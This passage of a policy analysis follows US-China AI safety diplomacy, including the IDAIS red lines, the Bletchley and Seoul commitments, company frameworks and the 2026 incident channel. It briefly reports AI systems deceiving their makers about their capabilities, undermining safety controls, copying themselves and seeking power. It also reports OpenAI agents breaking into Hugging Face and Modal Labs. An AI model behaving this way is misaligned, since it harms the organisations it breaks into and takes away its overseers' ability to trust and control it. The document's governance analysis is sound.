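The government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence co-hosted the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024. Geoffrey Hinton and some people from industry joined. Participants signed a statement setting out five "red lines" that no AI should cross. The signatories included Zhang Peng, the founder and chief executive of Zhipu, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research. The next day the scientists took the list to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*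 (2024), a release from the organisers, the officials "expressed enthusiasm".

In Venice that September, the group turned to enforcement. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* proposed that developers would have to show their own country's authorities that a new system would not cross the red lines. Countries could pressure each other by closing their markets to anyone who ignored the common standards. The scientists also wanted governments to prepare together for AI emergencies and to fund research on verification, the ways for one party to check another's claims. The signatories included Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland.

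At the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the scientists cited evidence that some AI systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They asked for compulsory safety tests and monitoring, red lines that an international body could help verify, and AI that is safe by design instead of needing safeguards later. The signatories included a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun and two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. The group again met senior Chinese officials and executives.

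The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, was mainly about people misusing AI. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the scientists expected attackers with little technical ability to gain some state-level hacking capabilities within a year, and thought biological attacks were "not far behind". In the full declaration, which appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the signatories ask governments and developers to decide how good at hacking a model must be before it needs testing and perhaps a delayed release. They want these thresholds in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They also want compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, and say the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate.

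The London statement mentions loss of control only as a future danger. This may make agreement easier, because a terrorist with an AI hacking tool threatens both the United States and China, and their governments can recognize that threat without believing in superintelligence. But the two governments could do everything the scientists asked for in London and still race to build superintelligence.

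### The Beijing red lines

The Beijing statement is the most specific of the five about what AI must never do.

- AI should not copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. Engineers can shut down one dangerous system, but they might never find every copy of it on other people's computers. Self-improvement could also start an intelligence explosion.
- AI should not seek undue power. A program that books business trips doesn't need its own bank account or a thousand extra servers. People could argue for a long time about what counts as "undue", however, because many useful tasks take some money and computing power.
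- AI should not help anyone build weapons of mass destruction. In this case the AI could be perfectly obedient, and the danger would come from its user.
- AI should not carry out serious cyberattacks on its own.
- AI should not deceive its makers or regulators about its ability to cross the other lines. A system that could do this might pass every test for the other four.

The scientists wanted to prohibit systems that are capable of these things, even if they have never done them. The best systems may no longer meet this strict standard. The Shanghai signatories thought that some AI was already deceptive in 2025. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI recognized the problem without the red lines, paused some of its own training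 and locked away the unreleased model, but nobody could have used the red lines to force it to stop.

The first red line is getting harder to apply. In June 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude models were writing most of the code added to its codebase. People still approve that code, but their approval is a weaker check if they can't read all of it. Zhipu's plan for a self-training model comes two years after its chief executive signed a statement against AI that improves itself without human approval. The plan can be consistent with the statement if Zhipu's engineers check and approve each step, but probably not if they only start the process.

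### Who signed the public statements

The head of a leading developer signed the Beijing meeting's list of limits. Such signatures are rare, as two better-known public statements show.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023, is a one-sentence warning about extinction from AI that requires no specific action from its signatories. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and a few employees of Chinese companies, including a research director at SenseTime.

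The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 went much further, asking that nobody develop superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed it, as Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reported, and so did Hinton, Bengio and Russell.

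Most of the company heads did not sign this time. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted signatories at eight developers and found six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI, but none of those companies' leaders. It found nobody from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, although Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* had mentioned researchers from Meta. Zhang Peng of Zhipu was the only chief executive of the eight developers to sign.

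Zhang Peng may have thought the ban would barely affect Zhipu. Three weeks earlier, according to Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030* (2025), he had said that the superintelligence available by 2030 would probably surpass people only in some respects. The statement was about full superintelligence, which he may not have expected Zhipu to build soon. He could also have signed because he was worried, and he had already signed the Beijing red lines.

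The other leaders may think superintelligence is unsafe even though they didn't sign the statement. They may have thought the ban would never happen, or that signing would annoy their investors. But they can't easily say they were only afraid of stopping alone, because the statement called for a ban that would apply to everyone.

In July 2026 some of them signed a milder statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI down, especially AI that designs its own successors. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want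 a pause" but wanted the option.

Nearly all the early signatories worked at American companies. A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 names from the first day, all but 18 of them people at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) doubted that China would join a Western-led slowdown just as it was catching up. By one measure, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from more than 1,300 points in May 2023 to 39 in March 2026.

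Several people building the most advanced AI in America have said publicly that it could cause human extinction and that the world should be able to slow its development. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin have gone further and called for a ban, but neither runs one of the companies that would have to stop.

### How the talks are meant to work

American and Chinese experts were discussing AI before the first IDAIS meeting. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since October 2019, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

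Much of this work is about definitions, and the dialogue has produced three reports on terminology. Two governments that mean different things by "loss of control" could sign the same agreement and later accuse each other of breaking it. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the Tsinghua centre, gives the example of the American and Chinese presidents' 2024 agreement that humans should always control nuclear weapons. Sun would like to extend the principle to other powerful weapons, but someone first has to decide which weapons count. He suggests that unofficial talks start on this, since scholars and retired officers can try out a definition without committing their governments to it.

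The talks also let participants get to know each other. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, worries that as AI becomes more autonomous and harder to understand, governments may mistake a malfunction for an attack. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American power company, officials in Washington might have only hours to decide whether Beijing had ordered it. It would help if one of them knew whom to ask in China and had reason to believe the answer.

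Finally, the participants can tell their governments what they have heard. This is easier for some of the Chinese participants than it may look from abroad. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes academics as one of the main routes by which policy ideas reach China's leaders. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, advises the State Council. Fu Ying, who signed the same three statements, is a former vice minister of foreign affairs and leads the Tsinghua centre. Zeng Yi sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy.

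Xiao argued for cooperation in an essay written shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. In Xiao's experience, many experts in both countries have similar worries about where AI is going, whatever their politics. Xiao recommended that the two countries talk more about advanced AI, set up better ways to warn each other of major incidents, and discuss how to test models, none of which would require either to build less. The reason given was that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons would hurt both countries.

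### What reached governments

The clearest result of these talks is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which a group of Chinese experts launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had announced in 2023. Singer and colleagues traced its origins through interviews and Chinese documents. Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng, all IDAIS signatories, were among the most important people behind it.

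These experts had worried about advanced AI for some time, and after the Bletchley summit and the creation of the first foreign AI safety institutes, they could ask for a Chinese one. In June 2024, several Chinese panellists said they would welcome such an institute during a discussion of AI safety at a conference in Beijing. Max Tegmark, an American physicist who had signed at Ditchley, also took part. That September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The association made its debut in Paris in February 2025.

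The association has much less power than the British body it was modeled on. As of June 2025, its main job was to represent China abroad and advise the government, and it showed few signs of testing Chinese companies' models itself. Singer and colleagues think Beijing probably supported it mostly to get a place in international discussions. They also see a speech by Xi Jinping as a sign that the association may be influencing China's leaders. The association is good evidence that worried scientists can get some support from the Chinese government, but not that they can get it to restrict a company.

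IDAIS texts have also appeared in official documents, though not binding ones. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, cites the Ditchley and Beijing statements by name in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), which describes ideas about AI governance. IDAIS may also have influenced the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has a section on assessing the risk of loss of control. The institute's executive director, Lam Kwok-Yan, signed the Beijing and Venice statements and could have brought the idea home, but by then a list of research priorities would probably have included it anyway.

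Statements by Chinese officials that resemble those of IDAIS are easy to find. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects them for readers who want an international agreement. In July 2026, Xi said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also called for early warning and emergency response systems, as the Venice signatories had two years earlier.

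But Chinese officials were talking this way before IDAIS existed. In July 2023, three months before Ditchley, China's ambassador to the United Nations said that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In 2021 an advisory body to the science ministry, chaired by Xue Lan, had called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Scientists like Xue may well have influenced Xi's language, but they could have done so without meeting any foreigners.

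China's safety framework of September 2024 is a closer match. It includes warnings about AI copying itself and seeking power, two dangers covered by the red lines that the scientists had presented to Chinese officials six months earlier. The timing is consistent with the scientists having influenced the framework, but Western researchers had been writing about both dangers for years, and the drafters could have read their papers. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 also resembles Xiao's proposal, but it is closer to the Cold War hotline, and both governments could have thought of it without his Tsinghua essay.

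IDAIS describes meetings with senior Chinese officials after the Beijing and Shanghai dialogues, but no similar meeting with senior American officials. In April 2026 Zeng and Xue spoke on a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders, who doesn't speak for the administration. That summer the United States sent a White House adviser to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance. The adviser emphasised adoption, economic growth and liberty, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Many of the other groups that had submitted written comments ranked safety first.

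### Doubts about the talks

The organisers choose whom to invite, and people who dismiss the risk of human extinction from AI are unlikely to travel to Venice to discuss it. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of what most Chinese scientists believe. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who signed the Shanghai statement, thought in 2025 that most of Beijing's influential advisers did not expect AGI soon.

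A government can still learn something from a small group if it already trusts the people in it. Xi sent Yao a public letter of praise in 2024, which is rare for a computer scientist. But the talks depend on a few people, and it isn't clear who could replace Yao and Fu if they retired or lost favour.

A more serious doubt is whether the Chinese participants can say what they think. University presidents in China are generally Party officials, and universities choose research that fits national goals. Xiao's essay is consistent with this. In it, Xiao asks Washington to change its "mindset" and stop treating China only as a rival, but asks for no such change from Beijing. Another of Xiao's essays, *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, suggests that China's own approach may offer others "a useful perspective". An American official could reasonably wonder whether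 Beijing encourages its scientists to frighten Americans into slowing down.

If so, it has also let them frighten people in China. At a government-backed AI conference in Shanghai in 2024, Yao said of AI that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." In February 2026 China Daily printed an argument against an AI arms race under the headline "Better slow than sorry". Chinese scientists can evidently talk about extinction in public, but they may be less free to say that a particular Chinese company or policy is making it more likely.

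The London statement is some evidence that Chinese scientists will accept limits that hurt Chinese companies. The signatories thought that delaying a release was particularly important for models with published weights, because developers can't recall the weights once they are out. Such delays would affect DeepSeek and Zhipu more than OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep the weights of their best models private. A statement written only to slow down the Americans would probably have left out the point about published weights.

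Some Americans also worry that the talks will teach China things it could use. They have reason to suspect Chinese AI companies. In September 2026, American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu of copying the abilities of American models on an industrial scale (Associated Press, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless. If it is true, the companies copied those abilities by training on the American models' answers, and cancelling scientific talks such as the Venice conference would not have stopped them.

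How much sensitive information participants could reveal depends on what they discuss. IDAIS publishes its conclusions, and a definition of "loss of control" has little intelligence value. A detailed discussion of how to test a model for hacking ability would be riskier, because it might teach someone how to hack.

Talks can also give the United States information about China. In July 2026, Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, defended the new official dialogue as a way to see where China's AI was going. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her asking whether Americans want to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This argument might persuade sceptics in Washington, but it might also lead the security services in Beijing to keep China's best scientists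 from attending.

### What would count as influence

Politicians were giving speeches about keeping AI under human control before IDAIS began, so such speeches are weak evidence that the scientists' talks influenced governments. It would be stronger evidence if a government adopted one of the scientists' less obvious demands. For example, China could require developers to show that a model won't cross the Beijing red lines before they release it, as the Venice signatories wanted. If the regulator cited the statement, or one of the rule's drafters said it came from there, there would be little doubt about the influence. The China AI Safety and Development Association could also get the power to test models and delay their release, which would mean its founders had influenced companies' conduct as well as diplomatic statements.

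A smaller test is whether Zhipu will publish who approves each stage of its self-training model and what would make them refuse. Its chief executive and chief scientist have both signed IDAIS statements, so it has less excuse than most companies for ignoring them. It could publish this without either government agreeing to anything first.

It would be a good start if senior officials in Washington met the scientists at all. A definition may be the most useful thing the two governments could borrow from the unofficial talks. The American and Chinese texts on their new incident channel still use different names for AI, and experts from Brookings and Tsinghua have spent years working on such differences in terminology. If the governments agree on what they have to report and take the wording from one of those experts' terminology reports, anyone will be able to check whether the two texts match.

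## What the Bletchley and Seoul summits got from governments and companies

Ministers, unlike the scientists in the unofficial talks, can commit their governments. They met to discuss advanced AI at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and later in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The United States and China signed the same warning at Bletchley. Agreeing on limits was much harder, and most of the specific promises came from companies.

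### One warning from both countries

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most advanced AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The harm could come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They also agreed that many of the risks were international by nature.

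This comes close to the risk recognition that matters for an agreement, because it describes a catastrophe that could cross borders. But the declaration doesn't mention superintelligence, AGI or extinction, so a government could have signed it without believing that superintelligence was possible. The dangers it names are mostly nearer-term ones, such as cyberattacks, biotechnology and disinformation.

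It could also have signed without changing anything it did. The countries "resolved" to cooperate and "encouraged" developers to be open about how they would measure dangerous capabilities. They would act "as appropriate", and their policies could differ according to national circumstances. None of them accepted a limit or an inspection, and the only date they gave was 2024, when they hoped to meet again.

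On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and several leading AI companies went further and backed a separate statement on testing models (*Safety Testing*, UK government, 2023). The group included the United States but not China. The Japan Times (2023) reported that a Chinese vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, attended a ministerial meeting that day, although Britain had not listed China among the "like-minded" participants and Wu was missing from the group photograph.

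### What China did not sign in Seoul

The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced one agreement among leaders, another among ministers and a third with companies.

The leaders of the same ten countries and the EU agreed to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024). They described safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals, and wanted AI to promote "democratic values". The hosts had invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* by CSIS, an American think tank, so its absence from the leaders' declaration doesn't show what it thought of the text. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, nevertheless describes China as having refrained from signing.

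The ministers' statement is a better test, because China was at that meeting. Twenty-seven countries and the EU agreed to the statement, but China did not, as MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported. Brazil and Ireland were the only other countries on the Bletchley list missing from it.

The ministers were more specific than the Bletchley declaration. They said a model could pose a severe risk if it helped terrorists make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work out when such risks become severe and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France.

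These dangers are much like the red lines that Chinese scientists and executives had signed up to in Beijing two months earlier, so China's refusal is weak evidence that it didn't recognise the dangers. Beijing may have disliked the ministers' support for outside evaluations of companies' models. It may also not have wanted to endorse the work of a group that had excluded it from the leaders' meeting the day before.

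### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it would handle severe risks, before the French summit in February 2025. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), describes what a company has to do:

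1. Assess a model's risks before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, with specific examples.
3. Explain which safeguards would keep the risk below those thresholds.
4. Go ahead only if the remaining risk is below them. "In the extreme", the company must not develop or deploy the model at all.

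Suppose a company decides that a model would be intolerable if it could teach a chemistry student to make nerve gas, and tests show that it can. The company could train the model to refuse such questions, block suspicious users and test it again. If students still got usable instructions, the company would have to keep the model off the market. Limiting the risk with safeguards is harder for a company that publishes its model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can try to remove the safeguards.

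The text lets companies choose their own thresholds, with advice from their governments "as appropriate", and decide for themselves whether a model has crossed one. They can change their approach as the science develops if they explain why, and they can keep sensitive commercial details private. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments as a step forward but thought they needed regulation behind them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

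In one respect, though, the companies promised more than either government has. The Seoul text doesn't make the duty to stop depend on what competitors do, so a company that couldn't make its model safe enough would have to shelve it even if a rival was about to release something similar.

### Who kept the promise

Three of the 20 signatories are Chinese. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, signed at the summit, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. None of the three appears among the companies with a published framework in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

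| Signatories' home | Signed | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 |
| China | 3 | 0 |
| Elsewhere | 6 | 3 |

The two American companies without a framework are Inflection AI and IBM, which only summarised its existing practices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gave the same total of eight companies without a framework in November 2025, nine months after the deadline. Zhipu still had none in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Mistral, Europe's leading developer, had none either, so the failure is not limited to Chinese companies.

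The gap between the countries is partly due to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind having frameworks before the summit, which the Seoul text drew on. Nine other companies have published frameworks since, though the summit was not the only reason. The Future of Life Institute notes that several developers updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe.

Chinese companies may also see less point in explaining themselves to the public. Chinese rules already require them to remove illegal AI-generated content and report it to the authorities, although those rules were not written to address catastrophes. The institute's reviewers, who included Zeng Yi, criticised DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba for leaving safety to the government, a strategy they called "complete passivity" for highly advanced AI. The Seoul commitments allow a company to give its government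 details that it can't publish, but still require it to publish a framework.

A published framework can have little substance. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 frameworks and found that vague wording made it hard to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54%, three times the median.

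The Future of Life Institute found that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. Some now take into account what competitors do, as companies would in an assurance game. Their position is understandable, but it differs from what they agreed to in Seoul.

It also makes the missing Chinese frameworks more important. If American companies will stop only when Chinese ones do, they need to know what would make a Chinese company stop, which Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI promised to publish.

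### China's own commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed domestic AI Safety Commitments coordinated by the AI Industry Alliance of China, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). That is far more Chinese companies than signed in Seoul. In January 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw Chinese companies' commitments converging with Western ones.

The companies promised to look for severe threats by attacking their own models, to be more open about what the models can and can't do, and to make particular people responsible for safety. Each promise has a counterpart in the Seoul text. But a company could keep all three without doing the hardest thing the Seoul signatories agreed to, which was to name a level of risk at which they would stop.

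DeepSeek, which did not sign the Seoul commitments, has gone further than the Chinese companies that did. On 3 December 2026 it published a policy on four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes the policy in enough detail to compare it with the Seoul commitments.

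| | Seoul commitments | DeepSeek's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | The company defines intolerable risks and gives examples | Three tiers, based on how a model compares with the best existing ones, plus "risk red lines" |
| Safeguards | Must keep risk below the thresholds | The highest tier needs a clear safety margin before DeepSeek publishes the weights |
| When to stop | No development or deployment if safeguards fail | No release if the risk is unacceptable |
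| Who decides | The company assigns responsibility and explains any role for outsiders | A committee of at least seven, mostly staff, with outside experts when needed |

A model goes in the lowest tier, where it needs a safety assessment but not the committee's approval, if it is less capable than the strongest model whose weights anyone can already download. If Moonshot published the weights of a model that was very good at hacking, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model could drop into the lowest tier without becoming any safer. DeepSeek could argue that releasing its own model would add little danger, since criminals could already use the stronger one. But if every company reasoned this way, the least cautious company would set the standard for all of them.

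The rule about stopping is also narrower than Seoul's, which covers development as well as release. That difference matters most for loss of control. The more capable of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released, and a rule about publishing weights would not have prevented the break-in.

The Seoul summit may not have influenced DeepSeek at all. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists almost the same four dangers, so DeepSeek may have been thinking of European regulators.

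Chinese companies' conduct has been mixed. In August 2026 Zhipu delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model and gave safety as a reason. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case at a Chinese laboratory, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The delay is a commercial risk for Zhipu because developers may build their products on another model while they wait.

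Most Chinese releases come with much less information. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a study of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released since 2021. The researchers found published safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results by the day of release. The companies may have tested others privately. The count also includes models released before the companies made any commitments, so it may understate how open they are now.

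### Paris, New Delhi and a network without China

The two countries reversed positions at the Paris summit in February 2025, when China signed the final statement and the United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance told the meeting that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. The statement focused more on access to AI, jobs and the environment, and did not include the thresholds that the Seoul ministers had hoped to propose.

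The names of the summits show the same change of emphasis. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit, and India an AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Much of the Indian summit was about spreading the benefits of AI to poorer countries. American politics explains only part of the change. The leaders at Seoul had already put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety, and few of the countries at these meetings build the most advanced models. The rest have more reason to ask for access to AI than for limits on it.

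The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, stayed closer to the original subject. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that the 2026 edition highlighted both China's national safety framework and the 17 companies' commitments. The newspaper evidently thought foreign recognition for safety work was worth advertising.

China is still outside the international network of AI safety institutes. At Bletchley, it agreed with the other countries to support an "internationally inclusive" network of scientific research on frontier AI safety. Six months later, the leaders in Seoul announced a network "among key partners". These were the ten countries and the EU that had already worked together on testing at Bletchley. The Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* describes American plans to bring the institutes together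 in San Francisco later that year.

China had no comparable institute when the network began. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which was founded later, does little testing of its own. The network's members also planned to share test data and information about what models can do, some of which could help China build better hacking tools.

The network could include China in some of its work without sharing all of it. For example, a method for checking whether a model hides its abilities during tests would help both countries and be of little use to a hacker. But Britain and the United States have each removed "safety" from the names of their institutes, and an institute that works mainly on national security will find it harder to invite China.

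### A common minimum or a free signature

On a hopeful reading, the two countries agreed at Bletchley on a minimum that later negotiators can build on. Neither has to persuade the other that AI could cause a catastrophe, because both have said so in writing. If Chinese officials dismissed loss of control as an American invention, Washington could point to Wu's presence at Bletchley and the text China supported there.

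The other reading is that both countries signed because the declaration required no action. When the Seoul ministers suggested working on thresholds, China did not join. Many companies likewise signed a promise to stop, but some of the most important ones weakened it as their models became more dangerous and stopping became more expensive.

The second reading explains the companies' behavior better than the governments'. China refused to sign the Seoul ministers' statement, though it was nearly as undemanding as the Bletchley Declaration, and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, which wasn't binding either. Besides what a text requires of them, both governments care about who wrote it, who attended the summit and how signing reflects on them. Because each has turned down an undemanding statement it didn't like, their signatures at Bletchley are slightly better evidence of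 agreement than they look.

The summits showed that participants recognised a risk, but not that they had accepted a limit. When the US government wanted Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026, days after the model's public release, it used an export-control order and cited national security. The government already had the power to stop a model. The summits did not establish that it would use that power to keep a promise to other countries, or that China would do the same.

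A company could show that its commitments mean something by losing money to keep them. If DeepSeek's committee held back the weights of its best model while Moonshot published a similar one, DeepSeek would lose users and show that it follows its policy even when doing so hurts its business. It would be equally informative if an American company refused to release a model that was ready to sell while a competitor was free to go ahead, since a company gives up nothing by holding back a model that isn't ready.

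For governments, the best test is the work that the Seoul ministers left unfinished. Washington and Beijing could agree on a threshold for a severe risk, such as how well a model can hack without human help. Signing would again require neither government to change anything if they set the threshold above what any existing model can do. But if at least one American and one Chinese model had already crossed it, each government would have to restrain one of its own companies.

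## What the two governments have agreed since 2024

Since 2024, Washington and Beijing have agreed that people should control nuclear weapons, that officials should talk about AI, and that the two governments should have a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. American officials say the two presidents also agreed in November 2026 on "minimum guardrails" and on human involvement in military decisions, but neither is in China's account of that meeting. The two governments have never agreed on a threshold for severe risk, and none of their agreements requires a company to slow down or hold back a model.

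### Nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who later testified to the Senate for Anthropic, co-led the American delegation. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology companies. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not meet for a second round before Biden left office.

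In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. Human control was already American policy, and American officials had been urging China to say the same, so only China's agreement was new.

The promise covers the decision to launch but not the systems that inform it. If an AI wrongly reported that enemy missiles were on their way, a president could order a launch in response without breaking the promise. Neither country can check the other's launch procedures. But Biden and Xi at least named a specific catastrophe and one way to make it less likely, which is more than the 2026 texts do.

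### Beijing, New York and Washington

Trump went to Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced that the two countries should build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the leaders had also agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The spokesperson wanted the two countries to promote AI's development and improve its governance, but did not name any dangers.

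The trade negotiators also had a new forum, a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods". The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* points out that this left AI and advanced chips "outside the room". The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how promising the new channels for talks were. Four months later, the two countries still had not signed anything on AI, as Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

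Economic officials took the subject up again. On 20 September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington, and they discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the Americans proposed the channel and kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Excluding the controls protected an American advantage, but it also meant that Bessent could not offer to relax them in return for a more ambitious agreement.

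China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". In diplomatic language, "candid" usually means the two sides disagreed about something.

On the morning of the Washington summit, 24 September, Trump wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that China's position was the same, as Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) records. But the Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards for AI at the White House that day while Trump resisted curbs.

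Two days later the governments announced the incident channel and a regular dialogue on AI. Trump could accept both without contradicting himself, because neither changes what the companies can do. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. That work could be just as useful if an AI accident looks like an attack.

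### One dialogue with two names

The governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed. The American account is from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted by The Korea Times, and the Chinese account is from Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
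|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "a dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agreed to establish" it |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |

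The purposes are so similar that the negotiators probably agreed on one sentence and each government then inserted its own name for the technology. The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. If China did agree to this, it has not acted on it, since Xinhua kept to "artificial intelligence" in September and November.

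Trump chose the new name because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, not because of how capable AI might become. A menu link on the White House website that used to read "Lead the World in AI" now reads "Lead the World in SI" (*President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead*, 2026), but it still leads to the same page on technology. An SI Dialogue could deal only with chatbots and deepfakes, so its American name is no evidence that either state is negotiating about superintelligence.

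The difference in names also doesn't show that the two governments disagree. They can settle on common wording when they want to. In May the White House based "strategic stability" on "fairness and reciprocity", and in September it added "respect", a word that Xi also uses. But the Council on Foreign Relations essay argues that the two countries use the phrase "strategic stability" to mean different things.

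The bigger problem with the September texts is that they don't name a specific risk. Two officials could exchange views on "risks and benefits" while one meant loss of control and the other meant unemployment. Both countries had been more specific at Bletchley three years earlier.

### What the incident channel does

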